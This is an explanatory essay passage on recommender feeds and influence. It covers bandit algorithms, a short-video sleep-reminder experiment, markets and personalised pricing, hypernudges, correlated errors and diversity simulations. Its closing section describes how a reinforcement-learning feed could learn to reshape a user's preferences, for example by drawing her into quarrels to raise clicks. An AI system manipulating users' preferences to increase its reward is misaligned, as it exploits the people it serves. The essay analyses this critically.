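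Lewis and Rao conclude that there is little "selective pressure" on advertising budgets, since a firm can be wrong for years about what its advertising does without finding out. They found similar companies in several American industries whose advertising spending, as a share of revenue, differed by a factor of more than five. Companies can have other reasons for spending such different amounts, so the finding only weakly supports their conclusion.

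These results do not contradict Hopkins. Lewis and Rao say the results may not apply to small firms, new products or television advertisements that ask for an immediate reply, and mail order resembles the last of these. A click, like a coupon, is easy to trace to an advertisement, because nobody can click on an advertisement they haven't seen. A system can quickly learn which advertisements get clicks, while the company paying for them still doesn't know whether they raise sales. Companies therefore have a strong practical reason to set clicks as the target, even if clicks aren't what they care about.

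### How many viewings a comparison needs

Even clicks are hard to compare when they are rare. Suppose that 1% of viewings lead to a click, and the advertiser wants to know whether a new version raises this to 1.1%. Zhou, Lu and Shallah (2023), in *All about Sample-Size Calculations for A/B Testing*, discuss a widely used rule of thumb for such comparisons. For response rates it becomes:

n = 16 · p(1 − p) / d²

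Here n is the number of viewings each version needs, p is the response rate, and d is the difference to be detected. The 16 is 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)², rounded. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5% when the versions are equally good, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of size d. With p = 0.01 and d = 0.001, the rule gives 16 × 0.0099 / 0.000001, or about 158,000 viewings per version. Detecting a difference half as large takes four times as many viewings.

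Large differences are much easier to find. If the new version doubled the response rate from 1% to 2%, the rule would require only about 1,600 viewings of each version. Hopkins didn't need such a formula to tell replies that cost 41 cents each from replies that cost $14.20, but a difference of a few per cent could easily have misled him.

The rule also assumes that the viewings are independent. But a person who likes one pottery video will probably like the next, so 400 viewings by one person are less informative than one viewing by each of 400 people. About 400 people who each scroll through 400 videos a day would therefore be too few, even though they would provide 158,000 viewings in a day. When Zhou and colleagues, who work at Apple, allowed for this dependence in one real case, an experiment planned for one week turned out to need four.

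### A bandit algorithm, step by step

An ordinary split test keeps showing the worse version to half the viewers until somebody stops it. In the example, the advertiser loses about 158 clicks this way. A bandit algorithm reduces the loss by showing the better version to more viewers while the test is still running.

The multi-armed bandit problem is named after slot machines, once known as one-armed bandits. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019) describes a gambler who faces several machines that look identical but pay out at different rates. He learns about a machine only by playing it. If he always plays the one that has paid best so far, he may never discover a better one, but if he keeps trying them all, he wastes money on bad ones. A news site that has to choose a headline for each visitor has the same problem.

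One of the oldest solutions is Thompson sampling, which *Online Learning* (2018), a survey of the field, traces to a paper from 1933. In the version that *Analysis of Thompson Sampling for the multi-armed bandit problem* (2011) sets out, it works like this:

1. The algorithm keeps two counts for each option, one of responses and one of non-responses. All the counts start at 1.
2. For each option it draws a random number between 0 and 1. The draws average out at the option's responses divided by the sum of its two counts. They vary widely while the counts are small and less as the counts grow.
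3. It shows the option with the highest draw.
4. It adds 1 to the right count for that option and goes back to the second step.

Suppose a system uses this rule to choose between pottery and football for Ines, and counts a response whenever she watches a video to the end. The responses below are invented, but the percentages follow from the rule.

| Video | Chance that the system picks pottery | What it shows | What Ines does |
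|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | Football | Skips |
| 2 | 67% | Pottery | Watches |
| 3 | 83% | Pottery | Skips |
| 4 | 70% | Football | Skips |
| 5 | 80% | Pottery | Watches |
| 6 | 89% | Pottery | Watches |
| 7 | 93% | | |

After six videos the counts are 4 and 2 for pottery and 1 and 3 for football, so the estimated response rates are 67% and 25%. The system now has a 1 in 14 chance of showing football next. Ines may like football, but the system has shown her only two football clips, and those may have been dull. Because it now seldom shows her football, it would take a while to correct its estimate.

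Bandit algorithms have many variants. *LOLA* (2024) describes one for choosing between competing headlines for the same article. It adds a bonus to each headline's estimate and picks the headline with the highest total. The bonus is large for headlines that few people have seen and shrinks as data comes in. *A Contextual-Bandit Approach to Personalized News Article Recommendation* (2010) covers bandits that also use information about the situation, so they can learn to show different articles to different readers.

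A big feed predicts responses with large models that it retrains on accumulated data, rather than keeping a small table like this one for each user. But *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (2017) points out that recommendation systems also generate much of their own training data, since their recommendations affect which responses they observe.

A bandit also needs a very large number of viewings to distinguish a response rate of 1% from one of 1.1%, because the arithmetic in the previous section still applies. But it uses fewer of those viewings on the worse version, and nobody has to choose the winner.

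### What changes when nobody reads the result

Hopkins's clerk could have followed the same four steps with a ledger and a table of random numbers. A mail-order firm that kept running whichever advertisement had the lowest cost per reply was already doing something similar. So neither learning from responses nor doing so by a fixed rule passes the property test for a difference in kind.

In mail order, a person saw the results of one advertisement before the next one ran. That person could notice that an advertisement was attracting people who only wanted free samples, and aim for customers instead of replies. She could also ask why an advertisement had worked, or turn down a profitable one because it was misleading, though nothing guaranteed that she would. Hopkins had little patience with "arguments around a table" and thought that the buyers should decide.

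In the run with Ines, the system went from even odds to 93%, though nobody at the company had a view about her or football. People at the company can look at the totals, but by the time they do, the system has already acted on the individual results. If something unusual changes what people watch, the system treats their responses as ordinary evidence of what they like.

### The sleep-reminder experiment

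*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) describes a field experiment on one of China's largest short-video platforms, built around a campaign to get people off the app at night. Twenty-eight celebrities recorded friendly videos of under thirty seconds telling viewers that it was late and time to sleep. The company presented the campaign as a social responsibility project and also used it to study how changing the ranking affects users and the recommendation system.

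Before the campaign, which ran from 29 April to 6 May 2022, the platform randomly assigned 10% of its users to a treatment group and the rest to a control group. Between 1 and 5 a.m., it added a small bonus to the ranking score of the reminder videos for the treatment group. The bonus made a reminder more likely to appear but did not guarantee it, and it ended for each user once one reminder had appeared. An average user gets about 400 videos a day, so the campaign directly changed at most one recommendation in 400 on the day it took effect.

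Luo and colleagues followed 100,000 active users from each group. About 18.5% of the treatment group received a reminder, compared with 2.3% of the control group. A third of all users never opened the app during those hours, and for many others the reminders still ranked too low.

The campaign had the opposite of its intended effect. During that week, the treatment group spent 14.75% more time on the app between 1 and 5 a.m. than the control group, and 2.18% more overall. These averages include the many people who never got a reminder. If the reminders caused the whole difference, the people who saw one because of the campaign nearly doubled their late-night use.

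The effects also outlasted the campaign. Late-night use was 6.9% higher in the first week afterwards and 3.6% higher in the eighth. Overall use stayed 0.8% to 1% higher for six weeks, after which the difference was too small to detect. The evidence for late-night use is strong in every week, but several weekly estimates for overall use are only marginally significant.

Two checks support the conclusion that the campaign caused the increase. Among people who never opened the app at night during the campaign, both groups used it equally. Time spent on live broadcasts, which the boosted ranking did not control, also did not change.

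#### The proposed mechanism

Luo and colleagues call their explanation forced exploration. They suggest that the system's estimate of how much some users liked celebrity videos was too low. It therefore showed them few such videos and got few responses that could have corrected the estimate. Ines was in the same position with football after six videos. When the campaign showed these users a celebrity, they responded, and the system revised its estimate.

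In the formal model, θ is the real strength of a user's taste for such videos on a scale from 0 to 1, and m₀ is the system's estimate of it. New responses move the estimate to

m = m₀ + ω(θ − m₀)

where ω, between 0 and 1, is the weight that the new responses carry. Since changing the recommendations has a cost, the system changes them only if m differs from m₀ by more than some threshold. Luo and colleagues call the range below the threshold the inaction zone.

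Suppose the user's real taste for celebrities is 0.6, the estimate is 0.2, and the estimate must move by more than a threshold of 0.1 to change the feed. If the feed rarely shows celebrities, the few responses it gets might have a weight of 0.1. The estimate then moves by 0.04 and the feed stays the same. If the responses during the campaign have a weight of 0.5, the estimate moves by 0.2, to 0.4, and the feed changes. It stays changed when the campaign ends, because the estimate is now closer to what the user likes.

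On this reading, the system detected a taste people already had. The campaign's message was to go to sleep, but the system learned from people's responses to it how to make the feed more interesting.

#### How well the evidence fits

The researchers could not look inside the recommendation system, so they inferred the update from what it recommended. In the eight weeks after the campaign, the treatment group's feeds contained a larger share of games, anime and sport than the control group's, and a smaller share of books, cars and farming. The shifts were small. Games made up 3.9% of recommendations in the control group and about 0.15 percentage points more in the treatment group. Across 38 categories, those that had often appeared alongside celebrity entertainment in people's feeds before the experiment tended to gain the most.

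The main rival explanation is that the reminders advertised celebrities and similar entertainment, so that the users changed and the system merely followed. To test this, Luo and colleagues measured how often people watched what the system recommended. If the reminders had worked as advertisements, this rate should have risen most in the categories closest to celebrity entertainment. It rose in almost every category, and the size of the rise was not clearly related to that closeness. They take the general rise as a sign that the system had become better at choosing individual videos, but accept that they cannot exclude some effect of advertising.

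Other parts of the evidence are weaker. The theory predicts the largest changes for users who had previously seen a moderate amount of celebrity content, since the system had most left to learn about them. The estimates follow this pattern, but the differences between the groups are not statistically significant. Celebrity entertainment itself gained only 0.6% in the weeks after the campaign, much less than games, which also fits the theory poorly. And people may watch different things at three in the morning, so some of the shift towards games and anime could be a result of staying up late rather than its cause.

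Luo and colleagues describe the effect as unusually large for such a small change to the feed, which is another reason for some caution. One short video can't fill a week of extra viewing by itself, so if this explanation is right, the system must have adjusted during the campaign. They say that the platform updates its models in batches rather than in real time, but they do not observe when any particular update happened. The result comes from one campaign on one platform and needs repeating elsewhere.

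The system learns from all its users together, so the campaign may have slightly changed the control group's feeds as well, which would make the measured difference too small. The reminders may also have worked as intended for people who had not used the app at night in the week before the campaign. Their late-night use was about 2% lower in the treatment group than in the control group, though the evidence for this is weak.

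The increase is well established, but the explanation for it is plausible but unproven. The experiment did not measure whether people enjoyed the extra viewing or later regretted it. It also can't show that every taste the system acted on existed before the campaign, because watching more celebrities might have strengthened people's liking for them.

The experiment also exposes a weakness in ordinary split tests, which usually measure how people react over a few days. Much of the effect in this experiment came later, probably because the system reacted to the people. Luo and colleagues add that a platform could deliberately use such campaigns to find out what else its users would watch, though they acknowledge that this would conflict with the aim of getting people to bed.

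### Users who steer the system

The people being measured have also long affected the measurements. Hopkins warned advertisers about coupons that anyone could exchange for a full-size package at any shop, because some customers, and even some shopkeepers, bought up newspapers to collect the coupons. He kept the dates of such offers secret and printed them in the Sunday papers, which were harder to buy in bulk. He also found that adding "Only one sample to a home" stopped most people from asking for more.

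Users of a feed can do something similar without cheating anybody. Ines might skip a pottery video she would quite like to watch, because she doesn't want a whole week of pottery. She might like a post about a local election so that the feed shows her more of them. Her skip is then a request about future videos rather than a reaction to this one, and it may reflect her considered wishes better than her usual behaviour does.

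Some people also try to steer what others see, which can work because a feed also learns from similar users. *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (Fedorova, Kitch and Podimata, 2026) reports an online survey of 100 users of platforms with such feeds, in which 32 said they had deliberately interacted with something, or avoided doing so, to influence other people's feeds. The survey is too small to show how common this is in general. Users have also organised campaigns to click on, like or comment on posts that they believe a platform is suppressing, such as those of Black activists or minority authors.

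Fedorova and colleagues built a mathematical model to test whether such a campaign can work. In the model, most users like popular items and a minority likes niche ones. The system observes only some of each user's tastes, so it keeps only the broadest patterns. This leaves out the minority's tastes, and the system recommends popular items to everybody. If enough majority users pretend to like a niche item, the pattern becomes strong enough for the system to keep, and the minority gets better recommendations. If the majority users overdo it, the system treats them as members of the minority and their own recommendations get worse.

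The platform can also gain from this. If its target is engagement, the extra clicks count towards it even though the people clicking have no interest in the item. Users who join such a campaign to protest against a platform may therefore be helping it meet that target.

Fedorova and colleagues also simulated a campaign with data from Goodreads, a site where readers list and rate books. They trained a small language model to recommend young-adult novels, and it mostly suggested popular books to readers who preferred obscure ones. They then altered the data to represent a campaign by 80% of the readers who mainly liked the thirty most popular books. Each of these readers added one of ten obscure titles to their shelves and showed an interest in some of the authors. Recommendations for readers of those obscure books improved significantly, and the model's overall accuracy hardly changed. Few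 real campaigns could recruit so many people, and the simulation did not include staff watching for coordinated behaviour, which a real platform may have.

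## Speed and scale: markets compared with personalised systems

Markets are harder to tell apart from learned systems than any of the other older influences. Prices respond to what people do, some within a fraction of a second, and affect nearly everybody. If frost damages the coffee harvest in Brazil, Ines may buy less coffee without hearing about the frost, because her usual bag costs more.

### Hayek on prices as signals

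The economist Friedrich Hayek gave the classic account of how this works in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), which argued against central planning. In his view, the knowledge an economy depends on never exists in one place. A shipper knows which steamers have spare room, and an estate agent knows about opportunities that will soon be gone. A planning board would have to turn such facts into statistics, which lump together things that differ in place or quality, and those differences may be just what matters for the decision.

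In Hayek's example, somebody finds a profitable new use for tin, or a source of supply fails. The price goes up, so the other users of tin use less of it or switch to a substitute, without needing to know which of these has happened. That makes the substitute scarcer, and its users adjust in turn. Tens of thousands of people end up saving tin without anyone ordering them to or knowing who they all are.

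Purchases move prices, and prices then change what people buy, so the two form a feedback loop. The feedback is usually negative, because a shortage raises the price and the higher price eases the shortage. It can also become positive, as when people buy houses because house prices are rising. *Social Physics* (Kertész, Barthelemy and colleagues, 2026) reviews simulated markets in which traders who react to one another produce bubbles without any corresponding outside shock.

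Hayek accepted that people who follow prices "usually do not know why they are made to do what they do". He thought this was one reason the price system is so little admired, not a fault in it. Following an influence without knowing its cause is therefore not new. But Ines can see the price of coffee, compare it with last month's and check the shop across the road, whereas she can't see the scores that put pottery at the top of her feed.

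### What a market lacks and a firm has

A market as a whole has no target. The coffee grower wants an income, the roaster wants a profit and Ines wants breakfast, but nobody adjusts the market to raise any one quantity. Economists can show that trade has efficient results under certain conditions, but no trader is aiming for that efficiency.

A market also has no model of each person. The price of tin combines what all its buyers are willing to pay into one number, without recording their individual reasons. Hayek admired this. A feed relies on a record of Ines in particular. It even collects something like the knowledge of time and place that he thought no central authority could obtain, such as that she paused for twelve seconds on a post showing a potter late on a Tuesday. But Hayek meant knowledge that people have and can act on themselves, while the feed has only a partial record of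 her behaviour.

Finally, no one is in charge of how a market price, such as that of tin, responds to a shortage, although exchanges and governments set trading hours and sometimes cap prices. The staff at X, by contrast, can change for every user at once how much weight its ranking system gives to replies.

These differences are large, but they may come from comparing the feed with the wrong thing. Markets contain firms, and firms have a target, a policy with an owner and often a model of the customer. In *The Nature of the Firm* (1937), the economist Ronald Coase quoted a description of firms as "islands of conscious power in this ocean of unconscious co-operation". Inside a firm, a manager directs production instead of leaving it to prices. A supermarket chain aims for profit, records what each loyalty-card holder buys, and has a head office that decides who gets which voucher. A platform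 is also a firm, so its feed is much more like the supermarket's head office than the market for tin. The features that distinguish the feed from a market don't make it new, because other firms have them too.

Sellers treated customers individually long before loyalty cards. Until large shops made fixed prices common in the nineteenth century, buyers in much of the world haggled, and traders based their asking price on a customer's clothes and eagerness. Price tags ended this because everyone could see that everyone else paid the same.

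Personal data makes it practical to go back to individual prices. Staff at the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) found that the firms behind pricing tools have access to many kinds of consumer data, including inferred data, and that these tools can influence the price a person sees. This finding doesn't show how often sellers charge people different prices. To learn more about actual practice, the FTC (2026) ordered nine major airlines, ride-sharing companies and food-delivery firms in October to supply detailed information.

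Regulators are acting before the answer is known. The FTC has proposed warning companies that they may break the law if they use personal data to set prices without saying so, Hong (2026) reports in *FTC moves to make retailers disclose use of ‘personalized pricing’*. New Jersey has become the third American state this year to regulate data-driven pricing, according to *Clean-Up on Aisle Three*, an analysis by the Future of Privacy Forum. The laws still allow familiar forms of individual pricing, such as discounts in a loyalty programme that customers choose to join.

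Individual pricing is a reasonable candidate for the protection test. A shopper who suspects that a price is too high can ask a neighbour what she paid. If the seller sets a separate price for each of them, the neighbour's answer no longer shows what price the shopper could have got. But customers who haggled didn't have this defence either, so pricing based on personal data would remove a protection only about two centuries old.

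### How often each of them changes

A system can be fast at producing new outputs or at revising the policy that produces them. Large stock exchanges are fast in the first sense. Their computers match orders and publish new prices in less than a thousandth of a second, but their trading rules may last for years. Prices in shops change much more slowly. The economists Mark Bils and Peter Klenow found that half of American consumer prices in the mid-1990s lasted less than 4.3 months, and many lasted much longer.

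Most online advertising space is sold in automatic auctions. When Ines opens a web page, advertisers' software bids to show her an ad, and the auction usually ends in about a tenth of a second. Her feed also selects new posts whenever she opens the app or scrolls far enough.

The models behind these selections change less often. In 2022 engineers at ByteDance, the company that developed TikTok, described a fast-updating system called Monolith, which trains on new responses as they arrive. It updated the parts of the model that represent particular users and items every few minutes, and the rest more slowly. A year later, engineers at Pinterest, a site for sharing images, described a system that took a person's latest actions into account immediately but retrained its ranking model only twice a week. A feed can therefore react to Ines's last skip as a new input to the same model, without having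 learned anything general from it.

Chatbots are slower still. Developers typically release a new version of the underlying model every few months, and the model stays the same in between, though it responds to everything in the current conversation and many chatbots also keep notes about the user. The long interval is partly a choice. In September 2025 Cursor, which makes software for programmers, reported that it updated the model that suggests programmers' next edits several times a day, using data on which suggestions they accepted. One round took about two hours.

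| Influence | New output | New rule or model |
|---|---|---|
| Stock exchange | Less than a thousandth of a second | Often years |
| Advertising auction | About a tenth of a second | Minutes to days |
| Feed | Each time the person opens it or scrolls on | Minutes (ByteDance, 2022) or twice a week (Pinterest, 2023) |
| Chatbot | Each reply | Usually months |

Speed alone does not pass the property test, because exchange prices change faster than any feed. The speed at which a system adjusts to a person, relative to how fast that person can notice and respond, might matter more. Professional traders solved this problem in markets by buying fast computers, while Ines has only her own attention to rely on.

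Suppose the share of pottery in Ines's feed rises from 5% to 10%. By the rule of thumb for split tests, she would need to count about 300 videos before the change and 300 after it to have a good chance of detecting the difference. An average user of the platform in the sleep-reminder experiment gets about 400 videos a day, so she could detect the change within two days. But hardly anybody keeps such a count, and it wouldn't show whether the feed had adjusted to her, potters had posted more videos, or an engineer had changed a weight. She would notice a swing as large as the one in the bandit example much sooner, but the system could make many smaller adjustments before she noticed any of them.

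Slow influences can escape notice too. Someone who moves to another part of the country may pick up the local accent over ten years and realise it only when a relative mentions it. A rise in the price of coffee is easier to notice because the new price is printed on the shelf. Whether people notice an influence depends on the evidence it leaves as well as on its speed.

### Yeung's hypernudge and Mills's reply

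The economist Richard Thaler and the lawyer Cass Sunstein define a nudge as a feature of the way choices are presented that predictably changes what people do without forbidding any option or significantly changing their economic incentives. One of their examples is a cafeteria that puts the fruit in front of the chocolate cake. In *‘Hypernudge’* (2016), the legal scholar Karen Yeung argues that nudges become far more powerful when software continually adjusts them to each person.

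Yeung compares a speed hump with the navigation in Google Maps. The hump is the same for every vehicle, so it slows an ambulance as well as a reckless driver. Google Maps gives each driver directions for a specific journey. Drivers can ignore an instruction, and the software then works out a new one from the car's new position and live traffic data. Such a system responds to the individual's behaviour and to trends in the whole population. It also sends data back to its designers, who can use the data for other purposes.

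Yeung describes the mechanism well but provides no measurements to support the claim about power. Her explanation also relies partly on priming, the idea that something a person has just seen makes a related choice more likely, and psychologists have failed to reproduce the results of several well-known priming experiments. This weakness does not defeat her argument, because people mostly click on the results near the top of a list, whatever the reason.

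The economist Stuart Mills (2022), in *Finding the 'nudge' in hypernudge*, replies that a hypernudge is a system of ordinary nudges that changes over time and in response to feedback, rather than a new type of nudge. Personalisation doesn't set it apart, because simple nudges can be personalised too. One American programme sent pupils text messages telling them to start their student aid application, finish it or check their documents, depending on how far they had got. The programme needed only an existing messaging service and a short script.

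Mills does find that the two systems differ in how quickly they react and how much data they use. The text messages went out at fixed times and depended only on the state of the pupil's own form. Google Maps reacts at once and also uses data on other people's traffic.

Personalised systems also respond again when someone resists their influence, whereas a single nudge does not. A driver who takes a speed hump too fast doesn't face another hump in response. When someone taking a driving test declines to become an organ donor, no official follows up by asking for just their kidneys, to use Mills's example. But if a driver ignores Google Maps, it immediately suggests a way back to the route. The only way to avoid all further suggestions may be to stop using the service, which is easy with a map but harder with a social network that all one's friends use. Mills calls the effort of repeatedly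 opting out the burden of avoidance. He adds that people also have to make sense of a system that keeps changing, and that they are the subjects of its experiments.

Suppose Ines turns down any one suggestion with probability 0.9. If each decision were independent, the chance that she would turn down twenty in a row would be 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. But real decisions are not independent. If all twenty suggestions are football clips and she finds football boring, she will probably skip them all. *What's Wrong with Automated Influence*, by the philosophers Claire Benn and Seth Lazar (2021), makes the same point about advertisements, that seeing one many times isn't like rolling a die until the right number comes up. A system that tries something different after each refusal comes closer to independent attempts than one that repeats itself, but experiments are needed to find out how much closer.

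Mills's account is the more useful of the two because it focuses on the effect of the whole sequence. It also makes the parallel with older forms of influence easier to see. A door-to-door salesman may respond to a refusal by offering a cheaper brush, and an aunt may keep suggesting law school for years. Persistence that adapts to the person therefore fails the property test.

Persistence used to take a lot of a person's time. A salesman who spent the whole afternoon on one doorstep couldn't be on any other, so most people were safe from him most of the time without doing anything to protect themselves. With software, another attempt takes almost no extra time or money. If people unknowingly relied on the old limit, they may have lost a protection that nobody designed. To pass the protection test, one would still have to show that easier persistence changes what people do, and not just how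 often they have to say no.

### Reach and different treatment

Yeung also points out that a speed hump affects only a vehicle or two at a time, whereas a single hypernudge from Facebook can affect millions of people at once. Reaching that many people is not new, however. Television did it too, and religious calendars did it long before electricity.

A learned system can treat a million people differently under one policy, and this ability seems more likely to be new than its reach. Television reached millions of people but could not show each viewer something different. Treating that many people individually took a great many salesmen, teachers or priests, each of whom used some judgement of their own.

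The closest older form of different treatment under one policy is probably the income tax. A tax authority applies one set of rules to millions of people and sends nearly all of them different bills. Insurers similarly charge different premiums, and mail-order firms sent different catalogues to different types of customer. So different treatment under one policy also fails the property test. But tax rules are public and usually change once a year, and the authority doesn't revise them every few minutes based on how people responded to their last bill. A feed combines different treatment with continual learning from responses, which makes it a case for the combination test.

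Personalisation makes criticism harder because users of a feed see different pages. When a newspaper prints something false, its rivals and many of its readers can see the same page and object. Benn and Lazar suggest that people might resist an advertisement if they knew that the same product was being sold to someone else with a quite different message. People would have to compare screens to find this out.

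### Why a shared error does not average out

When many people get advice from one system, the errors in that advice are more likely to lean the same way than if they had asked many different friends. Friends also give a lot of bad advice, but one may be too cautious about money while another is too careless.

Statistics gives an exact form to this. Suppose there are n influencers, and each of them pushes somebody's decision off by some error. The errors average zero in the long run and have standard deviation s, which is roughly the size of a typical error. The correlation between any two errors is r, where 0 means that they are unrelated and 1 means that they are identical. To find the variance of their sum, one adds n variances of s² each and n(n − 1) covariances of r·s² each. Dividing by n² gives the variance of their mean:

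variance of the mean = s²[r + (1 − r)/n]

The part with n in it shrinks as the number of influencers grows. The r by itself does not.

Suppose 1,000 people each ask an adviser how much to put into a pension every month, and the advice is typically wrong by £100. The table shows the typical error in the average contribution. The last column shows how many independent advisers would make the average equally accurate.

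| Correlation r | Typical error of the average | Equivalent number of independent advisers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | £3.16 | 1,000 |
| 0.01 | £10.48 | 91 |
| 0.5 | £70.75 | 2 |

With r = 0, the variance is s²/1,000 and nearly all the error cancels out. With r = 0.5, it is 0.5005s², about 500 times as large, and a thousand advisers together are no more accurate than two independent ones. Even with a million advisers, the typical error would still be £70.71.

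The correlation doesn't affect the accuracy of any one person's advice. Ines's own contribution is typically wrong by £100 in every row of the table. She might even do better with the shared system. If a program's typical error is only £50, but its errors for different people have a correlation of 0.5, each person's error is typically half as large as it would be with a friend's advice, while the average contribution is typically wrong by about £35 instead of £3. That matters to those who depend on the total, such as a government planning for a generation's retirement. Similarly, if navigation software overestimates how many cars a lane can carry, the drivers who follow it will all end up there at once.

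Real friends are not independent either, because they read the same newspapers and went to similar schools. Before the financial crisis of 2008, investors all over the world relied on the same few rating agencies, which misjudged many American mortgage securities in the same direction. Shared error is therefore an old problem. When a newspaper gives everyone the same wrong figure, the correlation r between their errors is 1, and a system that personalises its advice may well have a lower one. But one policy fitted to one set of data will probably have a higher r than a million separate friends would. How much higher has to be measured, because the formula does not give the value of r.

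### Stochastic manipulation

A system can also deliberately push many people in the same direction. Benn and Lazar call one form of this "stochastic manipulation", where "stochastic" means governed by chance. Each attempt is unlikely to change what a particular person does, but together the attempts change what the group does.

Suppose a company shows tailored posts to ten million voters, and each voter has a 1 in 1,000 chance of switching from one party to the other as a result. Any one voter will almost certainly not switch, but the expected number of switches is 10,000. Each switch takes a vote from one party and gives it to the other, so the expected change in the margin is 20,000 votes, which could decide a close election.

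If the voters respond independently, the total is also very predictable. Its standard deviation is the square root of 10,000,000 × 0.001 × 0.999, or about 100, so the number of switches will nearly always be between 9,700 and 10,300. Kertész and colleagues trace this idea to the nineteenth-century astronomer and statistician Adolphe Quetelet, who saw that the numbers of marriages and crimes in a population can be regular even when nobody can predict what an individual will do.

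Independence is a strong assumption here, because a scandal could make the message fail with all voters at once. By the last section's arithmetic, a correlation of just 0.001 between voters' responses would raise the standard deviation from 100 to about 10,000, which is as large as the expected effect. The company could then be reasonably hopeful about the total but not at all sure of it.

It could reduce the uncertainty by testing the message first, as Hopkins did with his towns. But to detect a rise in a party's support from 50% to 50.1%, the rule of thumb requires four million people per version. A big platform has that many users, while a local campaign can't reach enough people to detect such a small effect from its leaflet. Large scale thus makes it possible to detect small effects as well as produce them, although a platform would still mostly be measuring clicks rather than votes.

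Benn and Lazar are concerned that stochastic manipulation gives a few people power over whole populations, and whether such power can be legitimate is a question about responsibility. They don't think the manipulation gravely wrongs each person it reaches, because they argue that an attempt shows less disrespect when it is unlikely to succeed. They add that manipulation does damage even when it fails. If people believe that a feed controls their opponents' views, they have less reason to argue with those opponents in good faith.

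One of their examples is commercial rather than political. Shoppers who choose products with Amazon's Prime badge may each get a slightly better deal, while their purchases together help to drive Amazon's competitors out of business. No single shopper's choice noticeably affects those competitors, so no shopper has much reason to choose differently.

Ordinary advertising has always relied on reaching many people and persuading a small fraction of them. A television commercial that persuades one viewer in a thousand may be a great success, and Benn and Lazar themselves conclude that online advertising is generally not much more effective than other kinds. Political broadcasts also push everyone in one direction, but they usually face rival broadcasts that push the other way. A platform's ranking policy has no competitor within its own feed, which would matter if the policy favoured one side.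 The example doesn't show, however, that any platform's policy has decided an election.

### Simulations of individual and collective diversity

Recommendations from shops and music services are a simpler case of many small influences under one policy. They may make each person's choices more varied if they introduce people to things they wouldn't have found, but may also make the population's choices less varied if they introduce everyone to the same things. A chain of bookshops can have this effect too, by widening the choice of books in each town while making the selection more alike across towns.

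Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2026), in *The Diversity Paradox Revisited*, simulated this process with data on real purchases from Amazon and real listening on the music site Last.fm. After they had removed people with too few records, the Amazon data covered 1,021 people and 1,448 items, and the Last.fm data covered 366 people and 9,254 artists. They used these records to set up eight different recommendation systems and then let simulated customers make choices for two years. The steps were as follows:

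1. On each simulated day, a customer chooses as many items as the real person did on that date.
2. For each choice, the customer takes something from the system's list of 20 recommendations with probability η, which is called the adoption rate. Otherwise the customer chooses independently from a mixture of generally popular items, personal favourites and unfamiliar ones.
3. At the end of each month, the system retrains on the choices made so far, and the cycle repeats.

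The adoption rate ranged from 0, where nobody follows recommendations, to 1, where everybody always does. Barlacchi and colleagues measured diversity with the Gini coefficient, which economists normally use for income inequality. It is 0 if purchases are spread evenly over items and approaches 1 if nearly all of them go to a few. Someone who buys coffee nine times and a lamp once has a coefficient of 0.4. The individual measure includes only items that the person has bought, so it shows how evenly people spread their choices but not how many different things they try. Someone who buys coffee and a lamp five times each has a coefficient of 0, and so does someone who buys ten different things once each.

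At the end of the two years, customers who followed more recommendations generally had more evenly spread choices. The effect was strong for music and mild for shopping. Across the population as a whole, purchases in the Amazon simulations mostly became less evenly spread. With one system, SpectralCF, the collective coefficient rose from 0.71 when nobody followed recommendations to 0.95 when everybody did. When the adoption rate went from 0.2 to 0.8, purchases of the most popular item, coffee, rose by 36%, while purchases of an electrical outlet fell by 86%. With three of the eight systems, the overlap between different customers' purchases more than doubled from no adoption to full adoption. In the music simulations, it rose by 15% at most.

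*A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper by the same group, used only the Amazon data and reported that the feedback loop makes individuals' purchases more diverse but the population's less diverse. The 2026 paper revises the finding about individuals. It followed the simulated customers from month to month instead of comparing them at the end, and found that individual diversity fell steadily at every adoption rate. Customers who followed more recommendations started with more varied purchases, but their diversity still declined.

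The recommendations can't explain all of that decline, because the adoption rates included 0, at which customers ignore every recommendation. The rule for independent choices is a likely cause. It draws 40% of the options from a customer's own past favourites and another 40% from whatever is popular with everyone, so repeated purchases build up over time. The rule also gives the simulated customers little taste of their own apart from their history.

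The comparison between adoption rates is more informative, because everything else in the simulation starts out the same. It shows that one policy can spread each person's purchases more evenly while concentrating the population's purchases on fewer things, though this depends heavily on the method. ItemKNN, which recommends items similar to a person's past choices, directed some attention to obscure items, whereas SpectralCF concentrated it on the most popular ones. A customer could not tell from her own basket which of the two her shop was using.

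## When influence changes the preferences it measures

A system whose target is clicks can get more of them from Ines by becoming better at finding things she already likes, or by showing her things that turn her into someone who clicks more. The number of clicks rises either way and doesn't show which happened. Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *The problem of behaviour and preference manipulation in AI systems*, start from the computer scientist Stuart Russell's warning about the second method. In Russell's view, such an algorithm treats the user's mind as part of its surroundings and learns to alter it to collect more reward.

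### An example with two kinds of post

Suppose the feed shows Ines a batch of posts each round. She clicks on ordinary posts 0.4 times a round on average. She finds the other posts, quarrels between people she has never heard of, tiresome at first, so she clicks on them only 0.2 times a round. But she gets drawn in, and from then on she clicks on quarrels 0.8 times a round.

| Plan | Round 1 | Round 2 | Total |
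|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary posts | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Quarrels | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1.0 |

If the target covers only the next round, the system will show ordinary posts, which score 0.4 against 0.2 for quarrels. If it covers two rounds, the system will show quarrels, which total 1.0 against 0.8 for ordinary posts. Over ten rounds, the totals would be 7.4 for quarrels and 4.0 for ordinary posts.

Many systems that plan ahead give later rewards less weight. They multiply the next round's clicks by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, the following round's by γ², and so on. Over two rounds, quarrels then have the higher total if 0.2 + 0.8γ is more than 0.4 + 0.4γ, so γ must be above 0.5. If the rounds continue forever, γ only has to be above 1/3.

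The system also has to learn that showing quarrels increases later clicks. It must show them at least once and then credit the later clicks to the earlier posts. Reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which sequences of actions bring the most reward, is designed to do this. A feed that only predicts the response to each post would not plan such a change, but it could still gain clicks from one. If a friend sent Ines quarrels for a week, her clicks would rise to 0.8 and the feed would start showing her more quarrels.

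The figures don't show whether the change is bad for Ines. A good piano teacher could produce the same figures with a pupil who endures a month of scales and then plays for pleasure for years.

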